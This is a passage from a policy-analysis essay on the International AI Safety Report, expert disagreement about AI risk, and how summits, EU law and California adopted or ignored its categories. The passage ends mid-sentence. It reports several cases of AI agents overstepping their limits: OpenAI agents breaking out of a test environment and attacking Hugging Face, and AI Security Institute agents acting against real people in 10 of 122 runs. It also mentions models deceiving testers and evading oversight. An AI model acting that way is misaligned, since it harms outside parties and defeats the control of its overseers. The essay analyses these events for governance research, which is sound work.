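The senior advisers include some of the best-known people on each side of the argument about advanced AI. Like Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton has signed public warnings about it, and Stuart Russell has long argued that people could lose control of machines that pursue badly chosen objectives. But Arvind Narayanan calls AI a "normal technology" and expects it to spread through the economy over decades. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that argument with Narayanan, is in the writing group. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, forecast in 2024 that AI would add little to productivity over the next ten years.

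The editions record this disagreement openly. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that experts had no consensus on the likelihood or timing of the worst outcomes, such as humanity losing control of AI. Some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

Part of the experts' disagreement about AI risk is about what governments will do. The interim report attributes differing views of the risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what societies will do to limit the dangers, and how well those measures will work. Two experts who agree on everything about the technology can therefore still disagree about the risk of loss of control, if only one of them expects regulators to act in time.

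The 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new jobs to replace those AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. A labour minister who believes the first group might pay for retraining, but one who believes the second might need a way to support people whose skills are no longer in demand. Haas's theory requires experts to agree about which policies lead to which results, but the contributors have no shared view on jobs.

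Contributors now describe their differences more mildly. In 2024, and again in the first full edition by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, they wrote that they disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". In the 2026 edition, they wrote only that they "differ on some points". They may have come to agree more, or the narrower scope may have left them less to disagree about.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where AI researchers and executives often appear. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. Two people checked the output for 30 speakers. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and tested whether one person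 could hold both.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% |

Optimists and pessimists often make compatible claims about jobs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the labour market will recover without government help, and how much disruption is acceptable.

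Existential risk divides people more directly. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agree on what AI can currently do, and neither would accept human extinction, but they disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

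Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and each conclusion appears in many pairs, so one talkative guest can affect the percentages a good deal. The more useful result is that opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk and jobs, they differed mostly over forecasts and causes. This helps explain how Hinton and Narayanan can advise on the same report. They can agree on what a model did in a test without agreeing on what it will lead to. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts held structured discussions for months and barely converged, so a few rounds of comments on a draft are unlikely to produce more agreement.

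### What counts as evidence

The contributors do share some rules about evidence. The reference lists use an asterisk to mark any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors from AI companies, so readers can see which findings come from an interested party. The 2026 edition also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

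These rules are most helpful for harms that people can already observe. For the rest, the writers combine several kinds of evidence, and a reasonable expert could trust some of them much more than others:

| Kind of evidence | Example from the 2026 edition | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and competitions | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | A competition has no defenders trying to stop the agent |
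| Laboratory studies | AI-written text can change people's beliefs as well as human writing does | People may pay less attention outside an experiment |
| Forecasts | Predictions of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute | Nobody can score the longer-range ones yet |
| Theory | Arguments about systems more capable than today's | No past catastrophe exists to check them against |

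If an AI model deceives its testers in an artificial scenario, reviewers may disagree about whether the behavior is an early warning or just a response to a strange prompt. Atmospheric chemists had similar arguments about their models of the ozone layer, but they could eventually check those models against measurements taken in Antarctica.

Researchers outside the report's team also disagree about what to do with this shortage of data. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the standard of proof should be higher than in ordinary AI research, because alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, have to show that a disaster will not happen and cannot test a system until it causes one. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an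 independent check of its main claim. The review was tiny and had a single coder, but its result still makes it unlikely that such checks are common. If alignment researchers rarely verify each other's results, the report's writers have less to rely on when they assess loss of control.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature full of bold claims with little support. Some of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or awareness of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and institutions use AI now.

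Their criticism applies better to those papers than to the AI report, which defines loss of control by whether people can regain control, not by whether AI is conscious. They also left out blogs, books and commentaries, although they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place there. And they searched the literature in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. That attack is evidence about uncontrolled behaviour that they could not have considered, though it does not prove the case for an AI catastrophe.

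### A policy aim without policy advice

Haas defines a common policy enterprise as a shared set of practical problems, so a group can have one without recommending a law. The report makes no recommendations, but its contributors all agreed to help governments understand and manage the risks of general-purpose AI.

The interim report came close to giving advice in its conclusion. It argued from the precautionary principle (the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger) that resources were urgently needed to understand and address the risks, but it did not specify how much money was needed or who should provide it.

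Choosing a subject can also influence policy. Suppose a health minister commissions a report on rare, deadly infections. Even if the report recommends nothing, the minister's next meeting will be about infections rather than diabetes. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on emerging risks, which similarly directs attention to the most capable models and the companies that build them. The chapter on risk management describes testing, incident reporting and technical safeguards, so an official who finishes it knows much more about those options than about, for example, anti-discrimination law.

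The report's choice of subject still leaves most policy decisions to governments. According to the 2026 edition, open-weight models bring research and commercial benefits, but developers cannot recall them after release. Two ministers could accept this account and still choose different policies, one restricting the models and the other subsidising them.

Some contributors have also taken policy roles outside the report. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, advised on the interim report before taking a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to take such posts, but these two cases are little evidence about the other hundred contributors.

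### The community that Ahmed and colleagues found

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI safety epistemic community does exist, though a narrower one than the International AI Safety Report's contributors. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the research began, lists the activities they studied: online forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The people involved draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

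Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary student to illustrate how the community grows. The student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom), follows forum debates about AI and humanity's future, and decides to work on the problem. Later, the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the forums. At each step, the student meets people who already think that AI could be catastrophic, and learns from them which questions are important and what a good answer looks like.

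Funding also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the cause through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange collapsed, but the community continued, with members in companies, universities and policy organisations.

The worry is that a small circle could have a large influence on policy while its members mostly check one another's work. Navaie describes the study as an ethnography and draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar trade-off, in which researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building an intellectual world outside it, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

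Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition than Haas does. Following earlier work by the political scientist Hendrik Schopmans, they require shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not shared causal beliefs or a policy aim. They also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety researchers are more insular than, say, economists. They studied the community as a whole and did not trace its influence on the AI report.

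### One community, a meeting place or a borrowed frame?

The report's authors are hard to describe as a single epistemic community. Haas's definition requires shared causal beliefs, which they lack about loss of control and jobs. Cross's version of the theory allows an official committee to grow into a community. This may yet happen, since nearly all the senior advisers have now served together on two full editions. Better evidence than joint service would be advisers publicly defending the report's account of the problem when it conflicts with what they used to argue.

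Alternatively, the report may bring several communities together. Wang calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under the heading of safety. The report's three categories could work the same way, since someone who fears rogue AI and someone who studies bad chatbot advice can both write about "malfunctions".

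Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, describes a history in which groups of experts compete to define what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it, and policymakers inherit the results. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three such groups. One warns of an apocalypse, another regards regulation as a threat to progress, and the third considers surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias the urgent dangers. This division is based on one manifesto from each group, and manifestos tend to exaggerate differences. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) rejects the simpler picture of two opposing camps as a caricature. The report itself supports that objection, since it treats loss of control as a serious subject and people like Kapoor and Bommasani helped to write it.

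A third answer is that the AI safety community supplied the frame and a wider group of experts lent it authority. Loss of control has had its own section in every edition, although the evidence for it was thin and the experts disagreed about it. Bias also had a section until 2026, when the writers dropped it along with privacy and other topics. Some of the leading experts on those topics left after the 2025 edition, including Deborah Raji, known for audits of bias in facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use. They may have left because the report no longer covered their subjects, so their absence does not show that anyone pushed them out. The 2026 edition's new forecasts also rely on a method that Ahmed and colleagues found to be central to the AI safety community.

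This answer explains the choice of subject fairly well, but it makes the wider group sound too passive. Half of the pages on risk in the 2026 edition are about malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, which many people outside the AI safety community study. The section on jobs sets out economists' disagreements. The governments at Bletchley had also already named frontier AI as a special concern, so the writers did not get the frame from one source alone. Most plausibly, ideas from the AI safety community strongly influenced what the report is about, and a mixed group then argued over what it could claim.

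### Who gets left out?

If the frame comes largely from one community, the work of other researchers who try to make AI safe may no longer count as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Under this definition, someone who audits a hiring algorithm for bias is as much a safety researcher as someone who studies deceptive models. They find the definition appealing, but in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk.

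Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that a preoccupation with superintelligence weakens the governance of AI, though they take long-term risks seriously as well as current ones. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in a speech in London during the Bletchley summit. Wang recalls that Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.

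Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to Harris, because their 2026 edition has a section on exactly that kind of abuse. The edition also covers scams, misleading advice and the falling demand for young writers, all of which were happening when it came out, so it is wrong to describe the report as being about science fiction.

The reply works less well for the auditor. When a biased algorithm rejects a woman for a job, she suffers a present harm too, but the 2026 edition has no section on it. If the employer used a system built only to rank applicants, earlier editions would not have covered her case either, because they were limited to general-purpose AI. The writers can fairly answer that other assessments deal with discrimination, but any help for her then depends on her government reading those as well.

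## Did the definition survive from one AI summit to the next?

The texts that governments signed at the AI summits are a good way to check whether they took up the report's account of the problem. The report began at the first summit, and each main edition came out shortly before a later summit. Governments signed one text at each summit except Seoul, where leaders and ministers signed separate texts, so there are five to compare.

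| Summit | What comes first | Risk categories in the text | Mention of the report | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most capable AI | Malicious use; loss of control | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (leaders) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | None in particular | None | 10 countries and the EU |
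| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers) | Safety | Malicious use; loss of control | "Notes" the interim report | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Access to AI | Information integrity; several systemic topics, mostly as policy aims | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI | None | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

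### Bletchley and Seoul

Two of the report's three categories resemble a distinction that governments made before Bengio's team started writing. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the harm could be catastrophic whether or not anyone intended it. They also said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

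The Bletchley Declaration had no category equivalent to systemic risks. It acknowledged that AI poses risks in housing, employment and education, and it listed bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, but it did not attribute any of these to how widely people use AI.

The declaration does not mention the report. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists it as a separate result of the summit and describes it as a "State of the Science" report, led by Bengio, that would help build a shared understanding of frontier AI.

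Ministers described loss of control in much more detail six months later. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised two severe risks. A model might help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. Their possible criteria for judging a model include the wider system it becomes part of, which partly matches Dobbe's view that nobody can establish safety from the model alone.

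The ministers also planned to agree on thresholds, meaning the levels at which a risk would count as severe if nobody reduced it. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

The ministers' statement is the only summit text that mentions the report. In it, they noted the interim edition and looked forward to the final one, but in diplomatic language, noting a document does not mean agreeing with it. The interim edition came out the same month, so it probably had little effect on their wording, although experts nominated by their governments had already commented on drafts.

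China had signed at Bletchley. MLex (2024) reported that it attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreements.

A day earlier, the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU had signed the shorter *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and did not describe any particular danger. So safety was already one of several goals on the agenda before the Paris summit.

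### How access replaced risk

The first priority in the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is to make AI more accessible in order to reduce digital divides. "Safe" appears in the second priority as one of seven adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments, but did not set the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

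The Paris statement is still closer to the report than it looks. Of the six systemic topics in the report's first full edition, published the month before, the statement mentions jobs, the divide between countries, market concentration, the environment and intellectual property, and omits only privacy.

This overlap is poor evidence that the report influenced anyone, because governments and campaigners had been raising these topics for years. The Paris signatories kept much of the definition's third category, mostly as a list of policy aims, and dropped malfunctions and nearly all of malicious use.

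The International AI Safety Report then moved in the opposite direction. Its 2026 edition kept jobs but dropped the other four topics that the report had shared with the Paris statement.

The governments' declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi drops the words "risk" and "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on security comes third, after those on access to AI resources and economic growth, and recommends industry-led voluntary measures and policies that "enable innovation". The declaration mentions jobs as a reason to train workers and electricity as a reason to build efficient systems.

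The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, about two weeks before the summit. Its findings were supposed to inform the discussions there, according to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But the final declaration, which came out a day late according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), does not mention risk. Neither does the almost identical revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

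One reason for the change is that the host has a large say in a summit's agenda. Fortune reports that many participants hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A government whose country has no leading AI developer may well think the country is more likely to be harmed by being left behind than by a model that escapes control.

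The growing number of signatories also matters, because the New Delhi text had to be acceptable to the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, all of which endorsed it. De Pryck's criticism of consensus texts at the IPCC applies here too.

A growing number of participants cannot fully explain the change, because the G7, a small group of rich democracies, changed in the same way. Lawfare describes how the group's early enthusiasm for AI gave way to concern about safety and then to messages about prosperity. Its membership did not grow during that time, so its members must have changed their priorities.

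### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025), giving very different explanations.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the summit's statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

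Taken at face value, the British refusal is compatible with the report's definition. Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons are security matters, and the Paris statement had almost nothing on them. The American refusal is harder to reconcile with the report because Vance objected to the emphasis on safety itself.

The British explanation looks less convincing after New Delhi, because Britain endorsed a declaration there that also does not mention national security. Britain may have wanted good relations with India, or decided that a weak text was not worth another public refusal. The American endorsement fits what Vance had said in Paris, because the New Delhi declaration is about opportunity and contains no binding requirements.

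### Why did the United States leave the 2026 report?

American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version, as Bengio confirmed in February 2026. The Expert Advisory Panel also no longer includes the US Commerce Department's nominee. Most other governments stayed, and Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries that nominated a member, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU.

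Bengio reacted mildly in public, saying that the wider the agreement around the world, the better. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is not known whether the administration objected to anything in the report.

The decision may simply have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. At a UN Security Council debate the previous September, the administration had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That same month, Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held during the UN General Assembly to discuss international "red lines" for AI.

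But the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration less than three weeks after the report came out, which a general dislike of international texts does not explain. Neither document is binding, and the report does not even recommend a policy. The clearest difference between them is the subject. The report is a long account of what could go wrong with AI, while the declaration avoids the word "risk". This suggests that the administration minded the subject more than the international setting, though two decisions are limited evidence, and different officials may have made them.

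The American withdrawal gave Washington no power over the text, because the report does not need governments' approval. Haas's theory predicts that experts will stand by their account when a powerful sponsor changes its policy, and they kept the section on loss of control.

The loss to the report is mainly practical. No panel member now has the job of promoting its findings in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

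### Two forewords to the same report

Even the two ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition present it differently. Narayan, the British minister, writes mainly about trust and growth, and Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, about inclusion and access.

These are different definitions of the problem because they call for different remedies. If the main obstacle is that people do not trust AI, a government should pay for testing and for protection against attacks. Testing will not help much if the main obstacle is that only a few countries can build or afford AI. In that case, a government should share computers and data instead.

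The report's contents support the British foreword better than Vaishnaw's. An earlier edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, which Vaishnaw could have cited when asking for shared computing power, but the edition he introduces omits it. His foreword has more in common with the New Delhi declaration, whose first section is about access to AI resources.

### The Manchester Compact

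Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. In the meantime, Britain has taken the question of human control to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham was most worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

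- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's proposal addresses loss of control first and malicious use in the last guardrail. It leaves out systemic risks, and Burnham mentions jobs only as something AI could create. This makes the proposal much closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the text Britain had endorsed in New Delhi nine months earlier.

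The two middle guardrails also cover companies that manage dangerous systems badly, a problem that the report's three headings miss. An independent expert with access to OpenAI's test environment might have noticed before July that agents could get out of it.

Burnham relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, which had set out its concerns in a letter the day before. The institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

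The institute's evidence includes measurements of the length of cyber tasks AI can complete by itself. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) writes that the institute had found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. If the length doubled every five months, a system that could handle a one-hour task at the start of a year would handle one of more than five hours by the end.

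These figures describe what AI can do, not whether people can control it. They are stronger evidence that there is little time to prepare than that AI will escape human control.

The United States, a member of the G20, may be the main obstacle to an agreement. In September 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News also reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. An agreement without American support could still influence how other governments test models, but it would have little power over most of the companies that build the leading models.

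### Was it the report or the incidents?

The timing suggests that events did more than the report to revive attention to loss of control. The 2026 edition had a section on it, but governments left the subject out of the text they adopted about two weeks later. It returned to politics after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

American politicians reacted quickly. On 22 July, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described calls for new regulation and for other ways to test advanced models. By mid-August, members of Congress had demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

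The British government's AI Security Institute, which was advising ministers on loss of control, also had an incident. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asks what rules there are for reporting such incidents, whether developers test their systems well enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. The letter does not mention the International AI Safety Report. Burnham's guardrails on incident reporting and independent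 checks address much the same concerns.

The Prime Minister's Office announcement also doesn't mention the report. It credits the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The announcement also cites a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham believed AI tools had enabled. Investigators had not established who was responsible, so the attack may have been an ordinary crime committed with better tools. It is therefore a good reason to improve cyber defences but only weak evidence that people are losing control of AI.

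Interest in advanced AI was already growing before the July incident. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that G7 leaders had invited the heads of AI companies to their summit at Évian in France. The International AI Safety Report could also have influenced Burnham indirectly, because the AI Security Institute supplies much of its secretariat. Staff who spend months compiling evidence on loss of control are likely to use some of it when a prime minister asks for advice. The institute could equally have influenced the report, which cites its work.

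This sequence fits Haas's account of a crisis fairly well. Leaders faced something unfamiliar and turned to specialists, but these were government employees and company executives rather than the hundred or so experts behind the report. Those experts had kept the subject in every edition while it was getting less attention at the summits, which may have made it easier to take up again. Still, governments had agreed at Bletchley that advanced AI could raise "unintended issues of control", so Burnham did not need to get the idea from the report.

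If the subject came back because of the incidents, a 2027 without another one should weaken support for the compact. If governments still put human control first after such a year, it would be easier to believe that they have made a lasting change in how they define the problem.

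## Have governments adopted the definition in their own laws and policies?

Summit declarations cost governments little, because nobody has to obey them. Laws and national policies are a stricter test of whether governments define the AI problem as the International AI Safety Report does. A government can take up the report to three degrees:

1. *Citing it as evidence.* Officials use one of its findings, for example on cyberattacks, to support a policy.
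2. *Borrowing its categories.* They divide the subject into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and mean the same things by those headings.
3. *Assigning duties by its categories.* The heading a risk falls under determines who has to deal with it.

The first degree is compatible with almost any definition of the problem, since a minister who cares only about jobs can still cite the section on jobs. The third would change what companies and agencies have to do. Publicizing the report doesn't amount to even the first degree. For example, an Australian government web page presents the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues and names Australia's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The page is useful to readers, but it isn't a policy.

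A group of experts advising California reached the second degree. EU law, California's law on advanced AI, and the main AI policies of India, China, Britain and the US federal government have not reached the third.

### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act, but the report uses it as a heading for harm from wide deployment. Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that "the EU AI Act uses the term differently", for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". That phrase matches a plain-language explanation in the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, but does not appear in the Act's legal definition.

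That definition, in the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
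- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and then to their customers.

The first part makes the EU's "systemic risks" closer to the report's "emerging risks" than to its "systemic risks". Suppose publishers stop hiring junior copywriters because a cheap model, two years behind the best, writes well enough. The report would class this as systemic because so many publishers use the model. EU law probably wouldn't, because the harm doesn't depend on the most advanced capabilities.

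Lawyers have also found the definition hard to interpret. Theodoros Karathanasis argues in a paper, summarised in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant, and could cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it affects the market.

EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that this much training would cost tens of millions of euros. The experts who drafted the detailed guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties for such models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, so the Commission would have to adjust it or find another way to identify the most advanced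 ones.

### Four systemic risks that the report files elsewhere

The detailed guidance is a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter on safety and security. Every company that signs up to this chapter has to assess four risks, which an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies:

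| Systemic risk in the EU code | What it includes | Heading in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Malfunctions |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Malicious use |
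| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Malicious use |

None of the four falls under the report's heading of systemic risks. The report uses that term for subjects such as the labour market, while the other document uses it for subjects such as weapons.

The content still matches closely. All four EU risks have a section in the 2026 edition, though its section on weapons covers only biological and chemical ones. The code also allows for most of what the report dropped, but ranks it below the four. When companies look for further systemic risks, they have to draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. A company can examine bias and conclude that it is not a systemic risk from its model, but it has to treat loss of control as one because the drafters put it on the list.

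The two documents also classify unreliability differently. The report treats it as a type of risk, while the code lists it among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with discriminatory bias, misalignment, access to tools and weak infrastructure security. The code's classification is better in one respect, because an unreliable model does little harm until someone relies on it, as Dobbe had argued about the report.

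### The same bioweapon under two headings

If a chatbot gives a novice good instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the International AI Safety Report classes this as malicious use, which makes the novice the natural person to blame. EU law treats the same case as a systemic risk and places duties on the developer that apply long before the novice asks.

Under the European Commission's code, the developer first works out scenarios in which the model could contribute to such an attack, then tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and they must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Twenty working days is enough for most of these tests. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer cannot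 find qualified evaluators. If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. If the model is involved in someone's death, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning of the model's involvement.

The novice can still go to prison under national criminal law, but the developer's duties don't depend on the novice's intentions. The code covers accidents with biological agents as well as attacks, so a student who releases the virus by mistake raises the same systemic risk, even though the mistake would not count as malicious use in the report.

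A law built this way will not cover all deliberate harm. Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* examined how the AI Act covers malicious uses and found that the Act addresses some directly, while others depend on other EU laws, national rules or international initiatives.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The International AI Safety Report classes such images as malicious use. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The EU's definition of the problem therefore includes biased hiring algorithms, but the people they reject must wait longer for protection.

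The code also addresses companies that manage dangerous systems badly, a problem that none of the report's three headings covers. Companies must decide who is responsible for each part of managing systemic risk and promote a healthy "risk culture". They must run models in isolated environments to stop the models from copying themselves to outside systems, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The attack on Hugging Face began when an isolated environment failed. These duties address that kind of failure, though they might not have prevented the attack.

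### Where the EU got its list

The AI Act cannot have taken its description of AI risk from the report, because the European Parliament approved the law in March 2024, two months before the interim edition came out. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory text, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, starting with "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". Both phrases are in the Bletchley Declaration. The law and the report are similar partly because both draw on that declaration.

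The code is a harder case because its drafters worked between late 2024 and July 2025, when the report's first full edition was finished or nearly finished. Samwald and colleagues, the code's nine chairs and vice-chairs, include four contributors to the 2026 edition: Bengio, Marietje Schaake, Daniel Privitera and Markus Anderljung. Yet the passage that introduces the four risks credits only "international approaches". Another passage, which lists the bodies whose information companies should take into account, doesn't mention the report. It names the AI Office, the EU's own panel of scientific experts and, as an example of other initiatives, the international network of AI safety institutes.

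Counting only citations would therefore underestimate the link. But the chairs worked within a definition that legislators had already passed, and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts. In Dunlop's terms, they had considerable control over the means and much less over the ends.

### California borrowed the categories, then legislated without them

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm from AI, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, cites the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report and adopts its three categories with almost the same contents, including bias under malfunctions and copyright under systemic risks.

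California is the clearest case of the second degree of uptake, but the two groups of experts overlapped. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer helped write the Californian report and then joined the writing group for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the Californian group, was an informal reviewer of that edition. A government that takes advice from people close to the international report will probably hear its categories, which reflects the choice of advisers more than the persuasiveness of the categories.

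California's legislators then passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its opening findings credit the Californian experts, but it does not use the three categories. Instead it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

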